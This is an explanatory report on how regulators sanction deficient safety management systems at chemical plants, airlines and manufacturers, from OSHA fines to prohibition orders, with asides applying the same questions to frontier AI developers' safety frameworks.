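# Sanctions for deficient safety management: from fines to prohibition of operation, and their use on AI developers

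## Safety management systems and the sanctions that back them

A safety management system (SMS) is the set of policies, roles, procedures and checks by which an organisation finds hazards, controls them and verifies that the controls work. Chemical plants, refineries, airlines and aircraft manufacturers run such systems, often because the law requires it. Regulators inspect how these firms manage danger as well as the condition of their equipment. If an inspector finds that the management falls short of legal requirements (a deficiency finding), the regulator can respond with anything from a letter of advice to an order that stops the operation. The operator is the firm legally responsible for the hazardous activity, and therefore for managing its safety.

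### What an SMS contains

Aviation has the most clearly organized scheme, with four components. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, sets it out in Part 5 of its regulations, *Safety Management Systems*, available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules.

Under the first component, safety policy, the operator must name one accountable executive who has the final say over operations, controls the money and the staff, and signs the policy. This is meant to ensure that the person who answers for safety can also fund it. Under the second component, safety risk management, the operator describes a system, identifies its hazards, judges how likely and how severe the harm would be, and designs controls. It must do this whenever it introduces or revises a system, writes a new operating procedure, or discovers a new hazard.

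In safety assurance, the operator checks whether its controls are working. It audits its own processes, investigates incidents and runs a confidential channel through which employees can report problems without fear of reprisal. Under the guidance for inspectors in the FAA's *Safety Management System* (2026), if staff are not using a control as intended, for example because they missed their training, the operator corrects that directly. If they are using it as designed and it still does not work, the operator has to return to risk management and redesign it. The last component, safety promotion, consists of training and communication, so that employees know the controls exist and what to do when one fails.

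The parts of a safety management system work together when a plant changes a chemical process, for example by fitting a more powerful heater to a reactor to run it hotter. The US rule, the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires a written procedure for such changes. Before making the change, the plant must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any revisions to the operating instructions, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it. Somebody should notice at this stage that the relief valve was sized for the old temperature. The plant then updates its record of safe operating limits, trains the operators, maintenance workers and contractors whose jobs the change affects, and carries out a safety review before start-up. A new heater that meets the old design specification would be exempt from these requirements as a "replacement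 in kind".

Now suppose the plant manager skips the procedure and the reactor runs hotter for a year without trouble. The relief valve may be large enough, but nobody at the plant knows. An inspector who finds the paperwork missing has found a procedural deficiency, which is a failing in documents, roles, training or follow-up. A corroded valve would instead be a technical deficiency, a fault in the physical safeguards. The harder problem is what a regulator may do about the missing review when nothing has leaked yet.

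### Who must have one, and who inspects it

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, imposes the chemical rule just described under the name process safety management. It covers any process with a listed chemical at or above a threshold quantity, which is 1,500 pounds for chlorine and 10,000 for anhydrous ammonia. It also covers flammable gases and low-flashpoint liquids at 10,000 pounds or more in one location, except for fuel that the workplace burns itself and some storage tanks. Retail facilities, oil and gas drilling, and remote sites without permanent staff are exempt. Federal inspectors enforce the rule in some states, and state agencies such as Oregon OSHA enforce it in others. *National Emphasis Program (NEP)* (1993), an Oregon OSHA directive, sets the enforcement policy for that agency's staff. Employers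 must also audit themselves at least every three years, document that they have corrected the problems they find, and keep the last two reports.

The European law on major chemical accidents is named after Seveso, the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The current version, Seveso III, is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), which member states write into their own law. It applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities and sorts them into a lower and an upper tier. Every operator must have a written policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier operators must put it into effect through a full SMS and show in a safety report that they have done so, while lower-tier operators may use other suitable means. An annex lists what an SMS must address under seven headings, one of which is management of change. National authorities inspect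 upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, unless they have drawn up a programme based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. In Britain, which kept its version after leaving the Union, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) carries out these inspections jointly with the environmental regulator, and HSE's *Background for operators* says firms will pay for the inspectors' time.

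The FAA has required scheduled airlines to have an SMS since 2015. *Safety Management Systems* (2024), a rule that Congress mandated after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, extended the duty to commuter and charter carriers, commercial air-tour operators and the main manufacturers of aircraft, engines and propellers. Existing firms in these groups have until 28 May 2027 to comply. The FAA's own inspectors assess the SMS when a firm that needs one applies for a certificate, the licence an aviation business needs to operate, and again during routine surveillance. The inspectors have some latitude because Part 5 sets the outcomes an SMS must achieve and leaves the method to the firm, so a charter company with four aircraft need not copy a national airline's system.

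### From advice to loss of licence

Regulators in all three regimes can choose among responses that range from mild to severe. The mildest are advice and informal agreements to fix a problem. The FAA's enforcement order, 2150.3C, gives staff discretion to use "compliance" and "administrative" action as well as legal enforcement. A firm's record affects the choice. Under FAA *Order 8120.25*, which governs the oversight of manufacturers, officials consider what a company has done through its SMS when deciding how to respond to a violation, and how mature the SMS is when deciding how closely to monitor the company.

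An order to correct carries more weight because it sets a deadline. An OSHA citation is a written charge that the employer broke a standard, with a proposed penalty and a deadline for correction, which OSHA calls abatement. Under Seveso, the authority must tell the operator within four months of an inspection what it has to do, and must then make sure the operator does it. Fines are the next step, and the directive leaves their size to member states, provided the penalties are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". According to *FAA Enforcement Process*, an outline by ARSA, a trade association of repair stations, the FAA may turn to legal enforcement if a firm does not finish the correction it agreed to, which can lead to a civil penalty or action against the firm's certificate.

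Sanctions more severe than fines restrict the activity itself. A regulator can limit it, for example by amending an airline's certificate to bar a certain kind of operation, or by closing one unit of a chemical plant while the rest runs. It can suspend the whole business for a number of days or until some condition is met. It can also issue a prohibition order, which forbids an operation to continue or to begin. The Seveso directive requires member states to prohibit operation where the operator's measures against major accidents are "seriously deficient", and allows them to do so where the operator has failed to submit required documents on time. The most severe sanction is loss of the licence, after which the firm must requalify, if it can return at all. OSHA cannot impose this on chemical plants because it does not issue their operating licences.

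This order is only rough. A three-day suspension may cost a small carrier less than a large fine, and a prohibition order covering one storage tank may barely affect a refinery's accounts. The regulator's purpose in imposing a sanction matters as much as the sanction's size.

### Correction and punishment

A remedial sanction lasts until the operator has corrected the fault, while a punitive sanction is set according to what the operator did wrong. The FAA uses suspensions for both purposes. A suspension for a set number of days disciplines the violator and deters others, and it ends on the last day whether or not the firm has fixed the problem. An indefinite suspension ends when the certificate holder demonstrates that it meets the standard again, which might take a week or never happen. If an airline's risk assessment is broken, grounding the airline for thirty days and then letting it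 resume automatically would punish it without fixing the risk assessment. An indefinite suspension needs restart conditions that state what the operator must show before the regulator lifts it, because otherwise nothing determines when it ends.

The difference also affects what the authority must prove, and when. US law sets a five-year limit on proceedings to enforce a "penalty". In *Coghlan v. NTSB* (2006), a pilot argued that the FAA had waited too long to revoke his airline transport certificate. The Eleventh Circuit recounted findings that he had supported his application with falsified military records, and it rejected his argument. According to the law firm Shackelford's *11th Circuit Rejects Airman's Statute of Limitations Defense*, the judges accepted that the FAA had acted because the falsifications cast doubt on his fitness to hold the certificate, so the revocation was remedial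 and the time limit did not apply. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals in these cases, later cautioned the FAA that a suspension, unlike a revocation for lack of qualifications, may count as a penalty, according to Shackelford's *NTSB Rejects Airman's Statute of Limitations Defense in 5 Year Old Case*.

Double jeopardy, the bar on punishing someone twice for the same offence, depends on the same distinction between punishment and remedy. In *Dennis Lauterbach, Sr. v. Michael Huerta* the D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the permanent revocation of a man's pilot and mechanic certificates after a criminal conviction for fraud, although the FAA had already tried and failed to revoke them over the same events. The court called the revocation a civil, remedial measure to protect the public. It did so even though a permanent revocation leaves the holder nothing to correct, which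 shows that courts look to the purpose of a sanction more than to its length.

Both cases concern individuals who lied, and dishonesty bears on a person's fitness in a way that a late audit at a company does not. For a company, the question is usually whether its management is sound now, and old failings matter only as evidence of that. A missed hazard analysis from six years ago might support a fine if the authority acted in time, but it would be weak grounds for a halt today if the firm has since done the analysis properly. An authority that wants a remedial halt can, however, rely on what the operator cannot show. Seveso requires the operator to prove, at any time, that it has taken all necessary measures, so missing records can count against it even where nobody can establish that anything unsafe happened.

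Operators can fairly complain that a plant idle for a month loses the same money whether the regulator calls the order a remedy or a punishment. They can also object that calling it a remedy lets the regulator avoid some of the safeguards that apply to punishment.

### A certain cost against an uncertain accident

A management failing is often only weak evidence about future accidents, while a halt costs money from the first hour. In an invented example, a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $1 billion of damage, and bad management triples that chance. The extra expected damage is $200,000 a year. If a shutdown costs $200,000 a day, a week's shutdown pays for itself only if it produces a correction that lasts seven years and that a cheaper sanction would not have produced. If instead the management is so poor that the chance has risen to 1 in 10, the expected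 damage is about $274,000 a day, more than the shutdown costs, and the plant should stop at once. The right sanction therefore depends on how likely an accident is, which an inspector cannot determine from a missing change review alone.

The FAA faced a milder form of this problem when it extended its SMS rule in 2024. It estimated that building the systems would cost $47.4 million a year, excluding the cost of fixing any hazards they revealed, but it described the benefits only in words. Its best evidence was a review of 248 accidents among charter, commuter and air-tour operators between 2015 and 2019. It judged that an SMS could have mitigated 39 of them, all of which involved deaths or serious injuries. The FAA made that judgement after the accidents, whereas an inspector has to make it about one firm beforehand and then defend it on appeal.

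Artificial intelligence now raises the same question. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their closest equivalent to an SMS document is a safety framework, a written policy on how the company assesses and controls severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A typical framework describes the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the tests the company will run for them, and the safeguards it will have in place before going further. Suppose a developer trains a new model, skips the tests its framework requires, and uses the model internally. The model may be harmless, just as the hotter reactor's valve may have been large enough, but nobody has checked. An authority that ordered the developer to stop would impose a large and immediate cost for a procedural deficiency. It would also have less evidence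 than a chemical inspector, who can draw on decades of explosions to judge how much a skipped review matters, because the record of accidents from the risks these frameworks address is still short.

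## What makes a safety management system deficient

A safety management system is deficient when it falls short of what the law, or a commitment that the law makes binding, requires. A required element may be missing, as when a plant has no procedure for reviewing changes. The element may exist on paper while the staff do something else. Or the staff may follow it exactly and still leave the hazard uncontrolled because the procedure is poor. An inspector needs different evidence for each kind of deficiency, and the operator needs to write the procedure, get people to use it, or design a better one, depending on the kind.

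It also matters whether a failing is isolated or systemic, and whether it is procedural or technical. An isolated failing has a cause confined to one person, job or day, while a systemic failing comes from the way the organisation works, so it will probably recur elsewhere there. The table gives an invented example of each combination from a chemical plant.

| | Procedural, isolated | Procedural, systemic | Technical, isolated | Technical, systemic |
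|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing** | One process change has no safety review | The plant has no procedure for reviewing changes | One vessel has no relief valve | The plant's design standard omits relief valves for a whole class of vessels |
| **Unfollowed** | One new operator missed the training course | Supervisors routinely sign reviews after start-up | One technician left an alarm switched off after a repair | Crews on every shift silence the alarms |
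| **Ineffective** | One careful review overlooked a hazard | The review method discards credible accidents | One valve is too small | Engineers sized every valve with the wrong formula |

The technical failings often result from procedural ones, as when somebody chooses the wrong formula and nobody checks it. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Inspecting Major Hazard Leadership and Investigating Leadership Failures in Major Accidents*, a guide for the officials who enforce Britain's version of Seveso, covers how inspectors investigate this link after a major accident. They first ask whether the physical failure is linked to a weakness in the firm's systems for controlling risk. If it is, they examine what the senior leaders knew, what information they should have had, and whether they acted on it.

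Regulators use "systemic" in different senses. The FAA's order on manufacturers, *Safety Management Oversight of Design and Production Approval Holders* (2025), defines the term for companies that run one SMS across several certificates. A violation is systemic if a company-wide policy, procedure or process does not meet Part 5. An inspector who finds one must alert the FAA staff who oversee the company's other businesses, such as a repair station, because the same flawed procedure applies there too. Read strictly, this definition covers a badly written procedure more easily than a good one that everybody ignores, although the ignored procedure may be more dangerous.

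### Finding the evidence

FAA officials rate each manufacturer's SMS once a year on a four-step scale. An SMS is "present" if the company has defined and documented it, "suitable" if it fits the company's size and complexity, "operating" if it functions across the organisation, and "effective" if the company's safety performance shows continued improvement. NHVR, Australia's heavy truck regulator, recommends the same scale for audits. The steps correspond roughly to the three grades, but "effective" requires more than controlling hazards, since a system that kept risk low for years without improving would stay at "operating". A low rating is not a legal finding, so inspectors have to audit the company separately against Part 5 to establish a violation.

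A missing element is the easiest deficiency to prove, because the inspector asks for it and the company cannot produce it. Manufacturers must give the FAA access to their safety management system records on request, though they need not send them in.

To find out whether staff follow a procedure, the FAA has its inspectors start from a real event and work backwards. If a defective part got past a manufacturer's quality checks, for example, the inspector asks how the company learned of it, whether the company concluded that it faced a new hazard, had an ineffective control, or had failed to meet its own standards, and what it did in response. Inspectors can also pick an employee's confidential safety report and trace what happened to it. If a control went unused because the company did not provide the resources, the FAA groups that with failures to follow procedure.

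Ineffective controls are much harder to identify. The evidence would be bad results despite good compliance, but catastrophes are too rare to provide many results. The FAA advises its inspectors that objectives such as zero accidents have limited value for managing safety. A plant that can expect a disaster once in a thousand years will meet that target nearly every year, whatever its managers do. Inspectors therefore have to examine the operator's reasoning.

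An inspection in July 2025 shows how they do this. ONR's *Springfields Works* (2025) reports that inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation visited a British nuclear fuel plant to check how the company had decided which chemical accidents to leave out of its safety report. They worked through scenarios involving ammonia, nitric acid and nitrogen oxides, and walked round the areas concerned. The company had a method and had applied it, but after assessments had identified a level of harm, it dismissed credible accidents using qualitative arguments with little evidence. The inspectors judged the deficiencies significant, rated the site amber, and raised a formal issue for the company to resolve. In the terms of the table, the failing was procedural, systemic and ineffective. To establish it, the inspectors needed only to show that the company could not justify its conclusions, not that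 a leak had occurred or that any particular tank was unsafe.

Britain's *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) require inspections to examine technical, organisational and management systems together. Leadership and culture are harder to assess. COMAH inspectors score a firm's leadership from 10 (strong assurance) to 60 (no assurance), and a score of 40 or worse is likely to make them reconsider how they supervise the site. No British safety law specifically requires good leadership, so an inspector who wants to take enforcement action must link a poor score to a breach of some other legal requirement. Directors who do not routinely receive reliable information about major hazards, for instance, cannot judge whether the risks are under control, and that may breach the rules on managing safety.

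The FAA has had similar trouble. In 2020, a US government inspector general found that the agency's inspectors lacked guidance on how to evaluate an airline's safety culture, according to *Safety Culture Assessment*, a report from the FAA's medical research institute. The FAA responded with a research programme, and its *Understanding the Relationship Between Safety Culture and SMS Maturity* (2026) treats observed culture, processes and decisions as indicators of how mature an SMS is. These indicators can help an inspector decide where to look, but assessing them takes more personal judgement than noticing that a document is missing.

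### The British Enforcement Management Model

British inspectors use HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* to decide how to respond to a finding. The Environment Agency's *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*, updated in April 2026, confirms that the model guides enforcement at major-hazard sites. Inspectors may depart from the model if they record why.

Under the model, an inspector first checks for a risk of serious personal injury. If there is one, the inspector can prohibit the activity or seize the dangerous equipment before considering anything else. The remaining problems fall into two groups, which regulators elsewhere also separate, as WorkSafe New Zealand does in its *Enforcement decision-making model* (2026).

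The first group is failures to control a risk. For these failures, the inspector estimates the actual risk from how likely harm is, how bad it would be and how many people it would affect. The inspector then estimates the benchmark, which is the risk that would remain if the operator met the legal standard. The difference between the two is the risk gap, which can be extreme, substantial, moderate or nominal. HSE gives the example of an unguarded rotating bar on a lathe, where the gap is extreme because serious injury is probable and a guard would make it practically impossible.

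The inspector then considers how authoritative the standard is. Rules in legislation or an approved code are the most authoritative, followed by published industry guidance and then an inspector's own interpretation of a general duty. An extreme gap against a rule in legislation leads to an improvement notice, which is an order to fix the breach by a set date, and the inspector also considers prosecution. A moderate gap against published guidance leads only to a letter.

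The other group is administrative duties, such as submitting a safety case or reporting accidents, which do not control a risk directly. The inspector grades these failures absent, inadequate or minor. "Absent" includes a duty the operator has not implemented at all, so an existing procedure that everyone ignores can be graded absent. If the duty is in legislation, an absent or inadequate arrangement leads to an improvement notice, and a minor fault leads to a verbal warning. Inspectors do not usually prosecute for administrative failures that create no risk themselves, though HSE accepts that such failures may be evidence of poor management.

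The sanction for the hotter reactor of the previous section would depend on which kind of failure the inspector found. If a British inspector looked only at the missing change review and treated it as an administrative failure, the likely result would be an improvement notice. If the inspector also had the relief valve checked and found it too small for the new temperature, there would be a risk of many deaths, and the inspector might halt operation that day. HSE tells inspectors who find both kinds of failure to decide mainly on the control of risk. This is sensible where someone can measure the risk, but otherwise a serious management failure may look like a paperwork fault.

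After this first assessment, the inspector considers the operator's history and attitude, and usually keeps the initial response or moves it up or down one level. Relevant facts include earlier incidents and enforcement, the harm done, whether the operator deliberately sought an economic advantage, and whether the inspector trusts it to comply. No single step determines whether a plant is "seriously deficient", the Seveso threshold for a mandatory prohibition.

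### Four test cases

A serious accident can be weak evidence of bad management, depending on how much bad management raises the risk. In the previous section's invented example, a well-run plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year, and bad management triples it. If 50 of 1,000 plants are badly managed, then over a thousand years those 50 would have about 15 disasters and the other 950 would have about 95. A plant that has had a disaster would therefore have about a 14% chance of being badly managed, up from 5%, if nothing else is known about it. But if bad management raised the yearly chance of disaster to 1 in 10, almost every disaster would happen at a badly managed plant.

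The evidence against management therefore usually comes from the investigation, which may find that a procedure was not followed or a control was useless even though the documents were complete. The COMAH Competent Authority observes that in most major incidents somebody in the organisation had information suggesting that the safety barriers were weak. That is plausible, but it is based on firms that had accidents. Many plants that never had one probably have worrying emails in their files too, and without a comparison nobody can tell how well such signals predict accidents, so investigators have to be careful with them. HSE's model partly guards against hindsight, because inspectors base the risk gap on the harm that could have happened, not the harm that did. They consider actual harm later, among the facts that can move a case towards prosecution.

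A clean record is weak evidence of good management. After ten years, about 99.9% of the well-run plants in the example would have had no disaster, but so would 99.7% of those where bad management tripled the risk. The record can help rule out only very high risks, and even among plants with a 1 in 10 yearly chance of disaster, about a third would have had none. Small incidents are more common, so a long period without any would be better evidence, provided that someone was recording them.

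An operator without documents may still manage safety well. FAA inspectors recognise that a procedure can be unwritten, and Part 5 exempts an operator from some requirements, such as a system for internal communication, if one person does all the work. In a plant with 400 employees and three shifts, unwritten knowledge is lost when people retire, and the next manager cannot check a change against limits that nobody wrote down. The finding in such a case is "missing", and it justifies an order to produce the documents. The firm may have avoided accidents only by luck, but the finding does not prove that, or that the plant was dangerous in the past.

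Inspectors should expect a steady flow of internal findings from a working safety management system, so counting failures would make an operator that finds and reports its own look worse than a competitor that never looks for any. The COMAH guide suggests inspecting a firm's leadership when inspectors find significant gaps that the site had not identified itself, or when the firm acts only on problems the authority raises. How the operator learned of a failure is therefore evidence of whether its system works, and the FAA's inspectors ask about it first.

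Reporting a failure does not correct it. Cogent Skills' *Competent Authority's Messages to Industry*, a British summary of findings from leadership inspections, describes firms that did not monitor whether the actions from their audits were overdue or unassigned. An operator that reports the same fault every year and never repairs it has good detection but deficient correction. A weakness of HSE's model is that a history of related incidents can count against a firm regardless of who discovered them. An inspector who applied that factor mechanically would give firms a reason to stop looking for incidents.

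Suppose a law requires an AI developer to follow its own safety framework, and the framework calls for a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities before each release. The developer releases ten models in two years. It runs the full tests on seven and cuts them short on three, each time because a competitor was about to launch. None of the ten models causes harm.

The grade is "unfollowed". The three lapses out of ten have the same cause, so the developer is in effect following an unwritten rule that the release date comes first. That makes the failing systemic rather than isolated, even if the written framework is excellent. If commercial pressure is greatest for the most capable models, the developer also cut short the tests that mattered most. Under HSE's approach, deliberately pursuing economic advantage would count against the firm too.

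The developer could reply that the three models were small upgrades that did not need the full tests. This would be a good answer if the framework allowed such exceptions and the developer had written down its reasons before each release. Reasons given only when an inspector asked would be much weaker. The ten harmless releases do not help the developer much either, for the same reason that a clean record does not help the plant without documents. Some harms may also take longer than two years to appear.

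An inspector who picked three of the ten releases at random would have a 29% chance of finding complete tests in all three and so missing this pattern. Starting with the releases that had the tightest deadlines would be better.

### What a finding proves

An inspector's conclusion can also be wrong, and the chance that a finding of serious deficiency is correct depends on how common serious deficiency is. Suppose 5% of 1,000 operators are seriously deficient, and an audit catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The audit flags 40 of the 50 deficient operators and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so about 30% of the 135 flagged operators are deficient. These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any regulator's accuracy.

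A single flag makes serious deficiency six times as likely, but the operator is still more likely to be sound than deficient. The authority would have good reason to look again, but should not close a plant on the basis of one flag alone. A pass is more reliable, since only 10 of the 865 operators that pass are deficient.

An inspector who reports that a safety report does not exist is almost certainly right. Inferring seriously deficient management from the missing report is more doubtful, and the 10% error rate in the example applies to that inference.

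The result depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of operators are deficient. Regulators often choose whom to inspect because something already looks wrong, such as a poor record, a takeover or a change of senior staff. If 30% of the operators in such a group were deficient, the same audit would be right about 77% of those it flagged. Because inspected operators are often chosen this way, inspection results can't be used to estimate the share of deficient operators in a whole industry. HSE warned that its 2016/17 figures for major-hazard sites covered only the sites that received a rating and did not represent the sector.

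A second audit makes a finding of deficiency much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first audit's. If another team audits the 135 flagged operators with the same accuracy, it will on average flag 32 of the 40 deficient ones and 9.5 of the 95 sound ones, so about 77% of the operators flagged twice will be deficient. But one audit or the other will have missed 18 of the original 50 deficient operators. An authority that requires two findings before it acts will therefore make fewer false accusations but let more deficient operators continue.

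The improvement is smaller when both audits make the same mistakes. Suppose the first team wrongly flagged many small firms because their records did not fit the standard checklist. A second team using the same checklist will probably flag them again. If it flags 57 of the 95 sound firms and 36 of the 40 deficient firms that the first team flagged, only 39% of the firms flagged twice are deficient. If the second team and all later teams repeat every judgement of the first, the figure stays at 30%.

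Inspection teams can also repeat errors that favour the operator. If a firm's tidy records do not match what its staff do, every team that relies on those records will pass it. Under HSE's *Enforcement decision*, a line manager must state whether they agree with an inspector's completed assessment and sign it. This can catch faulty reasoning, but a manager who works only from the inspector's account will not notice what the inspector missed on site. To get independent evidence, the authority has to check other sources, for example by interviewing the night shift without its managers, comparing the training records with the rota, or removing the relief valve and measuring it.

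## Fines and orders to correct: OSHA citations

In the United States, the plant that ran its reactor hotter without a review has broken the law even if its relief valve is big enough. OSHA can cite it under the process safety management standard (29 CFR 1910.119). The proposed fine depends on how OSHA classifies the failing and how many violations it counts. The plant can delay both the fine and the correction by contesting the citation.

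### Inspection and classification

Some inspections follow an accident or a complaint, and OSHA schedules others. In 2012 inspectors visited the Westlake Vinyls plant in Geismar, Louisiana, under a national programme for chemical plants. OSHA cited the company for ten serious violations, mostly of the process safety standard, and proposed $67,000 in penalties (Insurance Journal, 2012). One failing was inaccurate information about the plant's piping and instrument diagrams.

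Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the agency's instructions to its staff, inspectors cannot issue a citation for a missing document alone. They must also show that employees were exposed to the hazard, normally within the six months before the citation. At the hotter reactor, operators work beside the vessel on every shift. The managers who fitted the new heater can hardly claim that they did not know about the change. They might argue instead that the violation happened when they skipped the review a year ago, so OSHA is too late to cite it.

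The inspector then classifies the violation. It is serious if an accident arising from it would probably cause death or serious physical harm and the employer knew of the condition or could have known with reasonable diligence. At this stage the inspector considers how severe the accident would be, regardless of how likely it is. An unreviewed change to a reactor that could explode is therefore serious even if an explosion is very unlikely. A violation is other-than-serious if it directly affects safety but would probably not kill or seriously injure anyone.

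A violation is repeated if OSHA has already cited the employer for substantially the same condition, usually within the past five years, and that citation has become final. The earlier violation can have been at another of the company's sites. If the employer never fixed the original fault, OSHA treats it as a failure to abate, which carries a daily penalty.

A willful violation requires intentional disregard of the law or plain indifference to safety, but not intent to harm. An employer can commit one by knowingly substituting its own judgement for what a standard requires. The plant manager who knew about change reviews but decided that this one was unnecessary would risk such a finding. OSHA does not normally use a company's voluntary safety audits to prove willfulness if the company promptly corrects the problems they reveal. This policy partly removes the incentive, noted earlier, to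 stop looking for faults.

### One violation or thirty

An inspector who finds the same violation in several places generally combines the instances into one item with one penalty. Inspectors also group violations of different requirements that amount to a single hazard. If the plant skipped the change review, left its record of safe operating limits out of date and never trained the operators on the new temperature, OSHA might treat all three as one hazardous practice and propose one fine.

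OSHA can also cite each instance of a violation separately. A 1990 directive reserved this for "egregious" willful violations, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2023), a pro-business legal group, estimates that OSHA did it fewer than twenty times a year. In 2023 OSHA extended the practice to certain serious violations, such as those involving falls and unguarded machines. OSHA's *Instance-by-Instance Citation Policy for Serious, Repeat, and Other-Than-Serious Violations* (2024) lets officials use it for serious and repeat violations of any standard. Another memo, *Violation Grouping and Discretionary Ungrouping* (2024), let them decline to group violations that are separate and distinct.

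The 2024 policy allows a separate citation for each instance of a violation only if the wording of the standard permits it and no single correction would cure all the instances. For example, OSHA should not cite an employer once per worker on a roof if one guardrail system that the employer already has would protect them all. Officials must also consider separate citations necessary for deterrence, and there must be an aggravating fact such as a death, a record of willful violations or a large number of serious ones.

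Under the single-correction rule, a plant with worse management can receive fewer citations. Suppose one plant has no procedure for reviewing changes. Writing a procedure would correct that failing, so it is one violation. Another plant has a good procedure but skipped it for thirty changes. Each change needs its own review, which points towards thirty citations. OSHA could try to cite the first plant for every unreviewed change as well, but it would have to document employees' exposure and the employer's knowledge each time. An inspector with limited time might cite only the missing procedure.

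### Setting the penalty

In a memo of 21 May, OSHA (2026) kept its maximum fines at their 2025 amounts. It adjusts them each year using the October figure for consumer prices, but officials could not produce that figure in 2025 because of the government shutdown.

| Type of violation | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Other-than-serious | $0 | $16,550 |
| Serious | $1,085 | $16,550 |
| Repeat | $4,256 | $165,514 |
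| Willful | $11,823 | $165,514 |
| Failure to abate | none set | $16,550 a day, usually for 30 days at most |

How OSHA classifies and counts violations affects the fine far more than anything it does afterwards. Ten serious violations at the maximum come to $165,500, which is $14 less than the maximum for one willful violation. Thirty willful instances can bring fines of up to $4,965,420 if cited separately, but at most $165,514 if combined into one item. The fine for a single failure to abate can reach $496,500 in 30 days.

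For a serious violation, the inspector sets a starting fine based on the severity of the likely injury and its probability, which is rated either "greater" or "lesser". If the accident could kill, the starting fine is $16,550 for greater probability and $11,823 for lesser. The inspector's judgment of how likely an explosion is therefore changes the starting fine by $4,727, although a 1 in 10 yearly chance of disaster carries a thousand times the expected damage of a 1 in 10,000 chance. The factors inspectors use to judge probability, such as how many hours a day an employee spends near the hazard, are better suited to an unguarded saw than to a rare explosion.

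OSHA then applies reductions, some of which it enlarged in July 2025. The current ones are in the penalty chapter of OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*:

- Size: 70% for employers with up to 25 workers nationwide, 30% for 26 to 100, 10% for 101 to 250, and nothing for larger ones. Small employers get different reductions for serious willful violations, up to 80%.
- Good faith: 25% for an effective, normally written safety and health management system, or 15% if it has only incidental deficiencies.
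- History: 20% for employers that OSHA and the state agencies have never inspected, or have inspected in the past five years without finding anything serious. A recent high-gravity citation instead adds 20%.
- Quick fix: 15% for a permanent correction, usually within five days of the inspector finding the fault.

Each percentage reduction applies to what remains after the previous one. Suppose the hotter reactor belongs to a company with 200 employees and no earlier inspections, and OSHA starts from $11,823. The reduction for size lowers the fine to $10,641, the 15% for good faith to $9,045, the one for history to $7,236 and the one for a quick fix to $6,150. An employer whose safety management system has major deficiencies loses the good-faith reduction, so this company would pay $7,236 after the other three, about $1,085 more.

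A willful violation qualifies only for the size and history reductions, and a repeated violation only for the size reduction. For employers with more than 250 workers, OSHA multiplies the starting amount by five for a first repeat and by ten for a second. Officials may withhold all reductions after a death. Fines have often been well below the maximum. According to Open Casebook's *OSHA Enforcement*, the average penalty assessed for a serious violation in 2001 was $959, when the maximum was $7,000.

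OSHA says its penalties are meant to encourage employers to prevent and correct violations, not to punish them. Under the distinction drawn earlier in this report, the penalties are still punitive, because OSHA sets them according to what the employer did and proposes them even if the employer corrects the violation immediately. The remedial part of a citation is the order to correct the violation.

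### Contest and settlement

An employer has 15 working days after receiving a citation to accept it, ask for an informal conference with OSHA or contest it. Contested cases go to the independent Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, whose judges hear the evidence. OSHA proposes the penalty, which the Commission then assesses. OSHA does not collect it until the employer has exhausted its appeals.

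Under section 10 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, contesting a citation also suspends an employer's duty to correct the violation. The time allowed for correction starts only when the Commission issues a final order, provided that the employer contested in good faith and not solely for delay. An employer that disputes only the size of the fine must still correct the violation on time. OSHA cannot impose failure-to-abate penalties for the months or years of litigation, because these also depend on a final order. Prosecutors can charge an employer whose willful violation of a standard killed an employee, but the prosecution generally puts the civil case and its correction requirements on hold.

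Employers have the most reason to contest the most severe citations, and contesting one can leave the hazard in place. Besides the fine, a willful finding exposes a company to prosecution after a death and can help victims' families sue, as EHS Today's *BP to Pay $21.4 Million OSHA Fine for Fatal Texas Explosion* (2005) explains. To avoid long cases, OSHA often agrees to relabel willful citations as "unclassified", a category that rarely leads to prosecution. In return, it can get the hazard corrected quickly and sometimes obtain commitments, such as outside audits, that go beyond the cited violations.

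### Why OSHA cannot close a plant

OSHA cannot issue a prohibition order. If its staff believe that a plant must stop immediately, the Secretary of Labor must ask a federal district court for an order under section 13 of the Act. The danger has to be imminent, meaning that someone could reasonably expect it to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. The inspector must tell the employer and the affected employees about the danger and the recommendation to go to court. Many employers would probably correct the problem at that point.

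A judge can order the employer to remove the danger and can bar people from the area. The Act exempts from the ban workers needed to correct the danger or to keep a continuous process, such as those at refineries and many chemical plants, able to resume normal operation without a complete shutdown. A temporary order that the court grants without notice to the employer lasts five days at most.

A management failing alone will seldom meet the test. The missing review at the hotter reactor shows that nobody knows whether the relief valve is adequate, but a court would want evidence that the vessel is about to fail. OSHA would have a much better case if engineers measured the valve and found it far too small. Some hazards fall between these extremes and could kill many people, but probably not this week. OSHA can issue citations for these hazards, but an employer can suspend a citation by contesting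 it.

### BP Texas City

The largest enforcement case in OSHA's history began with an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. Workers restarting a unit that makes petrol components overfilled a tower, and BP's investigators later found that the liquid had stood 20 times higher than it should have. A cloud of hydrocarbon vapour formed and ignited, killing 15 contract workers and injuring at least 170 other people. The investigators also concluded that BP had increased the toll by leaving people in temporary office trailers close to the unit's vent stack.

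OSHA issued BP 303 willful citations over its Texas City refinery and, on 22 September 2005, announced a settlement in which BP agreed to pay $21,361,500, nearly double the next largest fine OSHA had imposed. BP's profit the year before was more than $15 billion, so the fine was about half a day's profit. BP did not admit the violations, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP to pay $21 million in Texas City refinery settlement* (2005).

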